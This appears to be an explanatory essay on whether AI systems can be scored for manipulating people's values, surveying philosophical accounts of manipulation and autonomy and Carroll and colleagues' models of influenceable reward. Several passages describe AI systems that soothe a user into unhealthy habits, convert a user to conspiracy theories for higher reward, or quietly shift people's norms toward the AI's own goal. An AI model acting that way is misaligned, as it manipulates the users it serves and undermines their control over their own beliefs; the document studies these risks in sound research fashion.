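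*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) identifies a related difficulty in machines. An AI that learns its values from people has a reason to manipulate the learning, because the new values may conflict with its current ones. Armstrong described an "indifferent" agent that avoids this. If a designer marked the young man's goals as delicate, as Farquhar and colleagues suggest for political beliefs, the AI would gain nothing by turning him into a tuner. It would also have no reason of its own to suggest the idea, even if he would have been grateful.

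Some apparent changes of goal are only changes of plan. If the young man wanted to be a pianist so that he could earn a living among pianos, becoming a tuner is a large gain by his original goal, but if he wanted applause, it is a loss. To tell these cases apart, the AI has to know which of his aims are means and which are ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how hard it can be to learn this from behaviour. In its opening example, an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She might like vegetables, or she might eat them for her health. News of a pill with the same health benefits would be valuable to her only in the second case. The paper also gives a simple example in which confusing means with ends even slightly makes an AI perform very badly by the person's true standard.

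None of these measures can distinguish an adopted goal from an implanted one. Byrnes imagines an AI that brainwashes him into deeply wanting to make as many paperclips as possible, a goal he then pursues with a clever plan. Under one proposed test, a person has agency if an observer can predict the result they will bring about but not the steps they will take, as when a chess master is likely to win by moves that nobody foresees. The brainwashed Byrnes would pass this test and also score well on achieving his current goal.

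Cannell acknowledged that an AI could manipulate human desires, but replied that any powerful AI would have to solve this problem anyway. Byrnes takes him to mean that an AI would learn to protect itself from manipulation and could then protect people in the same way. Byrnes doubts this would work. An AI that wants paperclips has a simple reason to resist any change to its goals, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. But people often don't know what they want in the long run and are still finding out.

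One commenter on Byrnes's essay was more hopeful that a natural definition of non-manipulation exists. The commenter argued that any general intelligence has to break problems into smaller ones. If the part working on one subproblem could overwrite the goals of the others, the intelligence would never finish a complicated plan, so a working mind must already have some way of preventing this. Byrnes replied that people keep the larger goal at the back of their minds while they work on a detail. For example, someone drying a wool sweater for a party doesn't put it in a very hot dryer, because they remember that they want to look nice. The commenter answered that people do lose sight of the larger goal, and admitted that the argument didn't give designers a usable definition.

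Even a perfect way of protecting people's existing goals would not determine what to do for someone who is still forming them. A student who asks a chatbot whether she should become a nun is asking for help in choosing an aim, and may have no settled one for it to protect.

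## Does separating informing from manipulation need a theory of rational agency?

A designer who can't tell what the student ought to want could look instead at how the chatbot influences her. The chatbot could describe life in a convent and answer her questions, or play on her loneliness. Most people would say the description informs her and playing on her loneliness manipulates her, whether or not she becomes a nun. A score based on this difference would not depend on whether God exists or on what would make her happy.

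The score would need a definition of manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle wrote and revised in 2026, surveys more than a dozen attempts. Most of them place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and force. Four are especially relevant to AI, and they come apart over these three cases:

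- A doctor shows a smoker genuine photographs of diseased lungs. He already knows the risks, and she wants to frighten him into quitting.
- A chatbot tells a man that anyone as sharp as he is must have noticed that vaccines are safe. It offers no evidence. He is pleased and comes to believe it, and it is true.
- A preacher argues for half an hour that Jesus rose from the dead, and then the choir sings a hymn. A woman who came hoping to find a faith weeps during the hymn and converts.

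### Going around a person's reasoning

Some philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this means that the influence works without any input from the person's deliberation. This definition correctly covers one clear case of manipulation, which would occur if flashing "Drink Coke" on a cinema screen for an instant made people want a Coke, although popular accounts of such adverts almost certainly exaggerate their power. But it misses a teenager who nags his mother for a new phone until she gives in, since she may have thought about little else all week. It also misses guilt trips and peer pressure, because their targets deliberate throughout.

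The test would cover these cases if it counted every influence that isn't rational as manipulation, but then it would also cover behavior that few people would call manipulative. A man who wears a suit to a job interview hopes to make a good impression, although one outfit is poor evidence of what he is usually like. Someone who asks a bully to imagine being the victim is appealing to feelings as well as facts. A defender of the test could reply that suitable feelings are part of reason, but would then have to say which feelings are suitable, and the definition was supposed to settle that.

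On a more recent version, manipulators subvert reason. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator exploits the target's ability to respond to reasons in order to make the target respond badly. The target may do something he has no good reason to do, or do the right thing for the wrong reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that accounts like this are hard to assess until they specify which kind of reason they mean. Suppose a man wrongly believes that his medicine is poison. Given what he believes, he has a reason to throw it away, but given the facts, he has a reason to take it. A nurse who frightens him into taking it makes him act against the first reason but in line with the second.

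### Leading someone astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that bear on their situation. Desires should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to whatever matters most. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

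This account fits Iago, the villain of Shakespeare's *Othello*. He uses hints and a misplaced handkerchief to convince Othello that his wife is unfaithful, and stokes his jealousy until Othello kills her. The belief is false, so the jealousy is inappropriate. The account also explains why a technique can be sinister in one setting and innocent in another. A psychologist who uses conditioning to give a patient the desires he thinks he ought to have is providing therapy. Someone who describes starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight is not manipulating the listener either.

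Someone still has to decide what the ideal settings are. Noggle doubted that there was an objective standard for emotions, since reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or just annoyance. He therefore set the standard as what the *influencer* believes is ideal for the other person. This makes manipulation similar to lying, because you lie if you say something you believe is false, even if it turns out to be true. It also means people can tell whether they are manipulating someone, which they need to know to obey a rule against it.

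The account seems promising for a neutral measure, because nobody has to decide which beliefs and emotions are really ideal. Its weakness is that it never counts a sincere person as manipulative. Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears is not manipulating anyone, though he may be doing something worse. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, gives a more extreme counterexample, Egon, who thinks other people's beliefs and feelings are ideal whenever they serve his interests. Egon deceives people and plays on their emotions for his own ends, but by Noggle's test he can't be manipulating them, because he never moves them away from what he considers their ideal state. A chatbot trained only to get high ratings might be a little like Egon, if it has ideals for its users at all.

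Noggle has since widened his account. In 2025 he described manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake, which includes giving in against their better judgment. He means this to cover the case of the mother and the phone.

### Hiding the influence

A test based on secrecy might avoid arguments about ideals of rational agency. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Under this definition, an influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

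Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. A surgeon who knows this and picks the wording that will get consent is using a hidden influence, and the test correctly identifies it as one. She might protest that she has to use some wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this kind of excuse with the example of a man on a packed subway train to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Likewise, a chatbot has to choose an order and a tone for its answer, but this doesn't justify choosing them for an effect the user won't notice.

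The nagging teenager is a counterexample here too, since his mother knows exactly what he wants and how he is trying to get it.

The test may also cover too much when applied to AI. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that people understand so little about how AI systems work that much of their influence may already be covert. Researchers would also struggle to measure covert influence, because users can be wrong about what a system is doing, and asking them whether it changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes.

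### Not caring about reasons

The philosopher Michael Klenk compares manipulation to negligence. On his account, a manipulator influences someone without regard to whether the method reveals any reason to do, think or feel what the manipulator wants. This account works well for software that tries out different notifications and keeps the ones that bring people back to an app. The software is manipulative by Klenk's test because nothing in the process checks whether a notification gives people a reason to return, even if the designers never intended to mislead anyone and the software has no intentions.

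The test also covers a risk that remains after a designer has made sure that an AI's objective doesn't reward it for influencing what people believe. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that a language model can still learn manipulative habits by imitating human writing.

A man who hugs a grieving friend is a counterexample. He wants her to feel better and doesn't consider whether the hug shows her a reason to. Few people would call this manipulation. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen might, because he counts calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means as manipulation, but he thinks much manipulation is harmless.

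### The doctor, the chatbot and the preacher

The table shows whether each case is manipulation under each test.

| Test | Doctor's photographs | Chatbot's flattery | Preacher's sermon and hymn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without the person's deliberation | No | No | No |
| Uses any non-rational influence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Makes the person respond badly to reasons | No, if his fear fits the danger | Yes | Depends on whether the hymn gives her a reason |
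| Aims to move the person away from what the influencer thinks ideal | No, if she thinks the fear fits the danger | Unclear | No, if he believes what he preaches |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if he doesn't notice the flattery | Probably not |
| Careless of whether it reveals reasons | No, if she chose the photographs for what they show | Yes | Depends on why he chose the hymn |

The doctor's best defence is that the smoker knows the risk as a number but has never taken it seriously, so the photographs bring his fear into line with the danger. This defence requires a view about how frightened a smoker ought to be. Photographs of a complication that affects one smoker in 100,000 would still be genuine, but they might leave him far too frightened. Medicine can establish the risk but not how much he should fear it. A man who would rather enjoy his cigarettes and die at seventy may reasonably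 be less afraid than his doctor would like.

The flattering chatbot would score well on accuracy, since the man's new belief is true. Renzo's account still counts it as manipulation, because being clever is no evidence that vaccines are safe. This is an advantage of looking at how an influence works, because the man has learned to believe what flatters him, and the next flattering claim may be false.

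Noggle's test is hard to apply to the chatbot because it depends on what the influencer thinks is ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways around this, which are to say that manipulation needs no intention, that software only does something *like* manipulating, or that the fault lies with designers who took too little care. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a system intends an action if we can understand the system as planning with regard to how that action will affect some objective. They admit that this is hard to check without access to the system's internal model of the world.

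Under Klenk's test, the flattery is clearly manipulation, but the chatbot's good answers may be too. If the chatbot was trained only to get high ratings, it might cite a sound vaccine trial because users like it, which is also why it flatters them. A penalty based on this test would discourage both. The designer could avoid this by checking whether each answer contains a good reason, but would then need a standard for good reasons.

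By Noggle's test, the preacher isn't manipulating the woman, because he is sincere. He would be if he had lost his faith and given the same sermon. He probably passes the hiddenness test as well, because she knows what hymns are for and came hoping that one would move her. The result of Klenk's test depends on whether the preacher cared about giving her a reason when he chose the hymn. The result of Renzo's depends on whether the hymn actually gave her a reason to believe, and a Christian and an atheist will disagree about that.

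### Are standards of reasoning neutral?

Standards of good reasoning are norms about how people ought to form beliefs, so a measure that relies on "good reasons" or "appropriate fear" is not value-free. It can still be neutral between many moral views. People on both sides of the abortion debate can agree that a forged study is bad evidence and that an insult is not an argument. A designer would not need a view on abortion to penalise an AI for using either.

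Werner distinguishes disagreements about general norms from disagreements about how to apply them. Two people might agree that a shopper should attend to relevant facts but disagree about whether the pig's life is relevant to buying bacon. Noggle concedes that nobody has a procedure for determining what is relevant in a situation, and notes that this has long troubled AI researchers.

The hymn raises a disagreement about the norms themselves. The convert might say that she became aware of God during the singing, much as you become aware that someone has come into the room. If this can happen, the hymn helped her notice something. An atheist would say that the music gave her a strong feeling and she mistook it for evidence. Both could accept that beliefs need good grounds but disagree about whether this experience provides them.

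Authority raises a similar problem. A Catholic may accept a doctrine because the Church teaches it, and a patient may accept a diagnosis because a doctor gave it, both without checking. A rule against relying on authority would rule out both beliefs, though almost everyone thinks the patient's is sensible. A rule that allowed people to rely on trustworthy authorities would need a list of them, and Catholics and atheists would disagree about whether to include the Church.

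Some believers also hold that faith should go beyond the evidence. A measure that penalised any belief stronger than the public evidence supports would treat their faith as a defect. The designer could reply that an AI used by millions of people should rely on evidence anyone can check. That policy is reasonable, but a believer can fairly object that it isn't neutral about where knowledge comes from.

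Keith Dowding, a political theorist, has proposed conditions for democratic persuasion that would avoid some of these arguments. Under his conditions, people may appeal only to reasons they themselves accept and emotions they share. A preacher who believes in scripture could quote it, whatever anyone else thinks of it. But an atheist biology teacher could not reassure a Christian pupil by quoting a theologian who reads Genesis as poetry, unless the teacher accepted the theologian's reasons. The conditions would also bar a chatbot without emotions from appealing to its users' emotions.

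Looking for hidden influence doesn't avoid the problem. Whether influence is hidden depends largely on what the person noticed, and people fail to notice much of what good teachers do. A pupil may have no idea that her teacher ordered the examples to make fractions easier to understand. Susser and colleagues can avoid calling this manipulation because their definition also requires the influencer to exploit a weakness in how people decide. But an atheist might say that being open to persuasion by music is such a weakness, while the convert might call it a way of perceiving God.

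A designer can therefore identify some manipulation without a full theory of rational agency. Forged studies and invented quotations are bad evidence on almost any theory. So is the chatbot's flattery, since hardly anyone thinks a compliment is evidence about whether a vaccine is safe. The theory matters when the influence works through something that one side regards as a source of knowledge and the other does not.

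### Is manipulation wrong by definition?

If a designer defined manipulation as wrongful influence that stops short of force, nobody could say whether the preacher manipulated the woman without first deciding whether he wronged her. The atheist and the Christian would then return to their original disagreement.

The philosopher Allen Wood objects to definitions of this kind, comparing them to defining murder as wrongful homicide. He thinks a moral argument should point to the facts that give us reason to condemn a situation, and that "manipulation" is more useful as a name for those facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers share his preference. Someone designing a measure has a similar reason to share it, because people can agree on a record that a chatbot concealed its purpose and argue separately about how bad the concealment was.

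Manipulation also seems to be justified sometimes. Suppose a terrorist has hidden a bomb in a city and an FBI interrogator manipulates her into revealing where it is. If manipulation is wrong by definition, and he was right to do this, then he didn't manipulate her, which is hard to believe. Some philosophers say that his manipulation still counts against what he did but saving the city matters far more, so he should have used an honest method if one would have worked. Others say that manipulating her in such a case is not wrong at all, so he had no moral reason to prefer honesty. Marcia Baron combines the two ideas. On her view, some manipulation, such as a feint in a football match, is not wrong at all, while other manipulation is wrong unless something more important outweighs it.

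Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad. He thinks it seems bad only because people have extreme examples in mind, and that much of it helps people get along. According to the encyclopedia, though, people who call something manipulation usually mean it partly as a criticism. A definition that removes the criticism may suit a scientist, but someone who wants to prevent wrongful manipulation still has to say which manipulation is wrong.

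The same choice arises when researchers try to define manipulation by AI. Carroll, Chan and colleagues consider whether the definition should require harm. Changing the default on an organ donor form can greatly increase the number of donors, because people tend to leave defaults alone. This may be beneficial manipulation, though it arguably still harms people by bypassing their deliberation. If the definition requires harm, someone has to compare the person's situation with what it would otherwise have been, and choosing that baseline is again a problem. Without the requirement, the measure will include influences that nobody minds.

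Most philosophers define manipulation by features that people already have reason to dislike, such as deception, but don't make manipulation wrong by definition. Some of these features are easier than others for a designer to describe before judging them. People with opposed politics can usually agree on whether a chatbot concealed who was paying for its advice, but they will find it harder to agree on whether it made a voter angrier than the facts warranted, because that requires judging how much anger the facts warrant. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes, defining manipulation matters less than identifying the particular feature that makes people suspicious and asking whether it is a problem. This would suit a designer who only needs to know what to penalise.

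### Does manipulation depend on free will?

All these accounts assume that informing and manipulating really are different. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that the everyday idea of manipulation rests on a mistaken picture of free will. People often treat their own reactions as properties of things, so dirty nappies seem disgusting in themselves. He thinks they do the same with surprise. Other people are hard to predict, so they seem unpredictable by nature, as if each had a will that causes things without being caused by anything else.

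In this picture, you are manipulated when your action traces back to someone else's will. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, Bob seems to be the real source of the action, and you only his instrument. But everyone's will has causes. What you want depends on your upbringing, your friends and how recently you ate, and these have causes too. If you can trace the button press back to Bob, you can also trace it further back, to whatever made him lie.

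Byrnes concludes that an AI very good at predicting people would find no point at which a person's own will takes over. A sufficiently capable AI might come to think of people as a programmer thinks of an app, which the programmer edits without asking whether it is still free to be itself.

Byrnes also argues that "counsel" and "manipulation" partly express approval and disapproval. People who become good at influencing others mostly keep doing it and think of it as inspiration or leadership. He points out that the famous book is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, not *How to Manipulate People into Liking You*. An AI with a goal of its own and a desire not to manipulate might do the same, gradually shifting people's norms towards its goal while regarding each step as helpful advice.

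Byrnes considers whether the mistake might be harmless, since he could work at NASA even though the moon seems to follow him when he walks at night. But someone plotting a course to the moon relies on physics and ignores the illusion. He fears that an AI would similarly stop using the idea of manipulation as it got better at predicting people.

Approval can't be the whole difference between informing and manipulation, and Byrnes presents it as only one part. Someone can believe that the interrogator manipulated the terrorist and be glad he did, which would make no sense if "manipulation" merely expressed disapproval.

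Compatibilists, who think people can be free even if every choice has a cause, have a long-standing reply to the argument about prediction. They say autonomy requires a choice with the right kind of cause, such as the person's own weighing of reasons, rather than an uncaused will. A thermostat illustrates why perfect prediction need not remove the difference between informing and manipulation. An engineer can predict exactly how it will respond both when the room warms up and when somebody holds a match under the sensor. Both responses have ordinary physical causes, but the thermostat is tracking the room's temperature only in the first case.

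One commenter on Byrnes's essay likewise described a kind of manipulation without mentioning free will, in which Ann tells Hugh falsehoods or half-truths that predictably mislead him, and he acts on them in a way that gets Ann what she wants. Byrnes replied that a single example may not mention free will, but a lifetime of thinking in terms of free will still affects how people understand manipulation. He also accepts that there can be a precise idea close to a confused everyday one, and sees no point in arguing about whether the precise idea is "really" manipulation. It would be enough for a designer if it covered the right cases. The commenter's version covers Bob and the button but not the flattered man, because his new belief is true.

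Compatibilists still have to explain what makes a cause the right kind. Some of their opponents ask them to imagine that a scientist has reprogrammed someone's whole mind. If that person isn't free, they argue, then nobody is free if earlier events determine every choice. To answer this, a compatibilist has to say what the scientist does that an ordinary upbringing doesn't. A thermostat's manufacturer can say what it is supposed to track, but we have no comparable source for a person. The compatibilist therefore needs an account of what it is for a mind to work properly, which is a theory of rational agency. A Christian and an atheist might again disagree about whether the convert's mind was working properly during the hymn.

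John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in a comment that if a mind works by handing subproblems to separate parts, it must stop those parts from overwriting each other's goals. If general intelligence works this way, there may be a natural boundary around manipulation that doesn't depend on free will or anyone's approval, and an AI that understood people perfectly could still find it. But the parts of one mind usually serve a common purpose, which is a reason why one part shouldn't take over another. The preacher and an atheist who wants to talk the woman out of her new faith share no such purpose.

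Another commenter, who supported Wentworth, gave an example that suggests values may matter even within one mind. A man who needs to buy food might tie a string around his finger as a reminder, but he wouldn't consider making himself vomit so that he would be hungrier and buy more. Both plans would steer his future self. The commenter explained that the man rejects the second because he dislikes vomiting and thinks it unhealthy, which is a judgment about what is good for him.

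A different reply to Wentworth is more useful for telling informing from manipulation. If a mind discovered that certain strange strings of words could take it over, it would try to fix that weakness, but it would not try to make itself immune to evidence, alternative explanations or open disagreement. A designer could ask of any influence whether the person would want it to stop if she found out that this sort of thing changes her mind. Most people would probably be glad to lose a weakness for flattery. People may answer differently about hymns, since the convert might want them to keep moving her and an atheist might not.

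## Can the person's own judgment be the standard?

A designer who lets the convert and the atheist each decide whether hymns should move them does not need an opinion on whether music can reveal God. A score based on their answers would penalise the choir for moving the atheist but not for moving the convert. Neither the Church nor its critics could easily say that the score favoured the other side.

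But persuasion can change a person's judgment along with her beliefs. A thoroughly indoctrinated person usually approves of her indoctrination, so scoring influence by her approval would count the most complete manipulation as the most successful teaching.

### Approving of your own desires

Philosophers have worked on a version of this problem since the 1970s, when Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin tried to say what makes a decision a person's own. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, they wanted to explain which decisions deserve protection from people who think they know better. Their answer relies on desires about desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette (a first-order desire) may also want not to be controlled by that craving (a second-order desire). On their view, he acts autonomously if he approves of the desire that moves him, but not if he gives in to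 a craving he hates.

This account doesn't restrict what people value, so a hermit and a hedonist can both meet its standard. Their approval can also come from anywhere. Frankfurt held that what matters is whether someone identifies with a desire, whatever caused them to.

Suppose a cult cuts a woman off from her family and deprives her of sleep for months, until she adores its leader. She is glad that she adores him and ashamed of the days when she doesn't, so her devotion counts as her own by Frankfurt and Dworkin's test.

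A third level of desire could check the second, but then the third would need checking too. Frankfurt ends the series with a commitment that the person makes without reservation, when she sees no reason to keep deliberating. The cult's recruit meets this condition better than most people do. Someone who grew up between two cultures and feels torn between them may never meet it.

John Christman therefore added the history of the desire. Roughly, a desire is yours if you didn't resist the process that gave it to you, or wouldn't have resisted if you had paid attention to it, provided the process didn't stop you from reflecting. The recruit's desire fails this test because isolation and exhaustion stopped her from reflecting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two kinds of problem case for the theory. Someone may freely choose to give up her independence, as a nun arguably does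 when she vows obedience. Someone may also endorse a desire but reject the way she acquired it, like a violinist who loves music but still resents the father who beat her into practising. A single score for the change in the violinist's tastes couldn't capture both her love of music and her objection to how she came to love it.

Alfred Mele asks whether an influence bypassed a person's ability to assess and revise her own values. In one of his examples, Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because, over many years, she has come to value her work above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as gifted but has other interests. Their dean hires brainwashers, who implant Ann's values in Beth without her knowledge. When Beth reflects on those values, she endorses them as firmly as Ann does. Mele says Ann is autonomous in this respect and Beth is not.

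Ann and Beth would give the same answers to any questionnaire about whether they approve of their values. To tell them apart, a measure must use a record of what happened to them. An AI company often has a transcript, but somebody still has to decide which messages bypassed the user's judgment, and accounts of manipulation differ on that.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) groups Christman and Mele with philosophers who think self-government depends on being able to reason about one's own motives. It points out that reasoning has standards, which a person might reject for reasons of her own. A monk who treats every doubt about his vocation as a temptation may refuse to weigh the case for leaving. On these theories he could be wrong about whether he is governing himself, so his own judgment can't settle the question.

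Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, contrasts theories that allow an autonomous person to hold any values with theories that require her to be able to revise her values in the light of objective or fully reasonable ones. Under the second kind, values that clearly damage a person's own fulfilment can be evidence that she lacks autonomy. An AI that used such a theory to judge whether a nun is autonomous would need a view on whether convent life fulfils her.

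### Before or after?

People can also disagree with their own past and future selves without having been brainwashed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget this and order fast food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her. She ends up eating badly and feeling content. She approves of this outcome, though it would have horrified her when she gave the original instruction.

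An example shows why this is hard to resolve. A music service has two plans for a man who likes pop. Under plan A, it plays him pop for a year and his tastes stay the same. Under plan B, it plays him so much opera that he comes to love it. By his present tastes, A is worth 5 and B is worth 2. By the tastes he would have after B, A is still worth 5 but B is worth 9. He would therefore pick A now but B after his tastes had changed. If his present and later selves must both agree to any change, he stays with A, because B is worth 3 points less by his present tastes.

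The designer could add up the two selves' scores instead. A then gets 10 and B gets 11, so B wins. But if the present self knew this rule, he could claim that opera was worth 0 to him, and A would win by 10 to 9. The later self could respond by raising his own score to 12. Carroll and colleagues describe this strategic voting between selves and note that it has no natural end. Adding the scores also assumes that a point means the same to both selves, and nobody can check that by asking them.

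Carroll and colleagues built a general model of such cases. In the standard model of a learning AI, each step earns a reward R(s, a, s′), which depends on the situation *s*, the AI's action *a* and the situation *s′* that follows. They replace this with R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI's action can change θ as well as the outside world. To score a whole plan, a designer has to choose which θ judges each step. For example:

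- by the tastes the person starts with: Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)
- by the tastes the person has at each moment: Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules of this kind. The table applies them to the music service, assuming that A is what would happen without the AI and that plan B changes the man's tastes early in the year.

| Rule | Which tastes judge the plan | Choice | Main weakness |
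|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at each moment | B | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those he ends up with | B | Ignores what he wanted before |
| Initial reward | Those he starts with | A | Can lock him into his first opinions |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the AI | A | Can't help him improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | A | Often leaves the AI nothing to do |
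| Myopic reward | Those he has now, looking one step ahead | A, unless he enjoys the first opera more than pop | Misses later costs |
| Privileged reward | Those the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Requires the designer to take a side |
| Unanimity | All of them, and each must rate the plan at least as highly as inaction | A | Often allows only inaction |

The real-time rule scores each moment by how the person feels about it at the time, so it can reward an AI for changing what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. For Bob as he is, each step in which the AI does nothing scores 10. Showing him conspiracy theories scores -100 at the first step but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later step of showing them scores 100. Over two steps, doing nothing totals 20 and showing him conspiracy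 theories totals 0. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100, so the AI converts him.

Existing systems resemble some of these rules. A recommender that counts clicks as they happen roughly follows the real-time rule. Training a chatbot on ratings people give after reading an answer is closer to the final rule, because only the rater's final judgment counts.

Judging everything by a person's original wishes doesn't reliably prevent unwanted influence either. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, then under the initial rule the AI keeps him one, even if he later starts to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues adapt another case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. Under the initial rule, the AI talks him into poetry and keeps him at it while he is miserable. The natural-shifts rule leads to the same result,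 because Derek would have kept his ambition if the AI had left him alone.

The unanimity rule is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A plan π is allowed only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ the person could come to have

EU_θ is the plan's expected value, as judged by the person in state of mind θ. The AI picks an allowed plan only if no other allowed plan is better for some selves and worse for none. This protects Bob from conspiracy theories, because the Bob who dislikes them vetoes them. It would also stop the music service from ever introducing the man to opera.

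In one example, unanimity even allows an AI to frighten someone. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one less than he aims for, so he drinks one. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. Both the original Charlie and the anxious Charlie prefer two to one, so neither objects. Carroll and colleagues say this result is hard to assess. The rule takes into account how much Charlie drinks and how worried he is, but whether the AI told him the truth about dehydration is not a separate factor.

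They conclude that every rule either permits influence that seems undesirable or is too cautious to be much use. Their examples are tiny, and they acknowledge that they chose the numbers and judged the results themselves. But one clear failure is enough to show that a rule doesn't work everywhere. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people can help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

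### The same numbers for Bob and Diana

Carroll and colleagues also give a stronger argument against the idea of a neutral score. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI fitness trainer can leave her there or nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but after exercising she is glad of it and wants the AI to nudge her the next time she is tired.

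Diana rates the nudge at −100 while tired and at 100 once energised, the same ratings Bob gives conspiracy theories before and after he believes in them. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. A formula based only on which selves approve, and how strongly, has to treat the two alike.

One objection is that the description leaves something out. Carroll and colleagues consider this, and doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant. In this case, the missing facts are that conspiracy theories are mostly false and exercise is good for people. But adding them means scoring the influence by truth or usefulness, and the designer used people's own approval to avoid arguing about those. Most people would probably not mind plan B when the service plays opera, but the scores could still be 5, 2 and 9 if it played the sermons of a small sect instead.

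### Preferences about changing

The man who would rate a year of opera only 2 might still wish he loved it. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) think an AI has to know about wishes like this. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them. A recommender that gradually gave this author a taste for mushrooms would be helping. Ashton and Franklin criticise both the penalty on unnatural shifts in taste and the method of removing an AI's incentive to change people, because neither takes account of whether the person welcomes the change.

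People also care how their preferences change. Someone who hates mushrooms might be happy to learn to like them through cooking lessons, but furious if a subliminal advert had the same effect. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call such attitudes "preference-change preferences". A designer could use them to treat a hymn as a welcome influence on one person and an intrusion on another, without deciding whether hymns are a legitimate influence in general.

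Ashton and Franklin suggest asking for consent. If a recommender could predict how a video would change someone's preferences, it could ask them first. Film ratings similarly warn people about a film's content, although they don't predict how it will affect anyone. In the two-plan example, the service would ask the man whether he wants to become an opera lover, and his answer could settle the matter even though he wouldn't enjoy the first few weeks. Carroll and colleagues agree that their model would be better if people could express such wishes directly.

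Ashton and Franklin admit that an AI could get around this by changing what people want to want and then getting their consent. They don't know how easy that would be. They say these higher-level wishes are more stable than everyday preferences, though something like a serious illness can change them.

Asking people for their judgment also influences them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people often form their preferences when asked for them, and that the wording and order of the questions affect what they prefer. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they were unsure beforehand. "Would you like to broaden your taste in music?" will probably get more agreement than "May we change what you enjoy?", though both describe plan B. Once the man has said yes, choosing may itself make him like opera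 more.

A person can also wish they had different preferences, and that wish isn't always the one to trust. Franklin and colleagues mention people who have racist instincts and wish they didn't, and most of us would side with the wish. But a gay teenager from a strict religious home may wish he weren't attracted to men. His parents might call this wish his conscience, while others might say he absorbed it from them. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak wish about one's preferences should not automatically override a strong preference. A designer who follows this advice still has to decide how much weight to give each.

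### Changes that nobody can preview

Consent works best when people know what they are agreeing to. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices they can't know. Someone who has never had a child can read about parenthood and talk to parents, but on Paul's view they can't know what it will be like for them until it happens. Having the child may also change what they care about, so they can't judge its value in advance by imagining it and consulting their present preferences. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice can ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become.

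A religious conversion may be like this. A student who asks a chatbot whether to become a nun can't fully understand how it would feel to hold the values she will have after ten years in a convent, so she can't give fully informed consent to them. The chatbot could sensibly ask whether she wants to find out, but a skilled cult recruiter would ask the same question.

Nora Ammann, who works on the philosophy of AI alignment, argues that whether a change in values is legitimate depends largely on whether people shape the change themselves. For example, someone who takes a course hoping to learn to love opera can't yet fully appreciate what she is aiming at, but she chooses to pursue it, and she can notice if it isn't going well and stop. Someone whose tastes shift because a feed shows him whatever keeps him watching has much less say in how they change.

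Ammann also counts it as a harm if an AI prevents people from changing. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of what happens when people put a number on what they value. For example, when a school introduces grades, teachers and students focus on raising them and give less attention to curiosity and wisdom, which grades don't record. Over time, people become less able to notice that something is missing. An AI assistant could have a similar effect on someone's whole life if it recommended hobbies according to a fixed list of his values. Its suggestions would steadily get better at suiting who he already was, but he might never come across a hobby that would have changed him.

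This is a serious objection to the unanimity rule and to any other rule that protects present tastes by default. It also counts against asking people to list their preferences about change and then enforcing the list.

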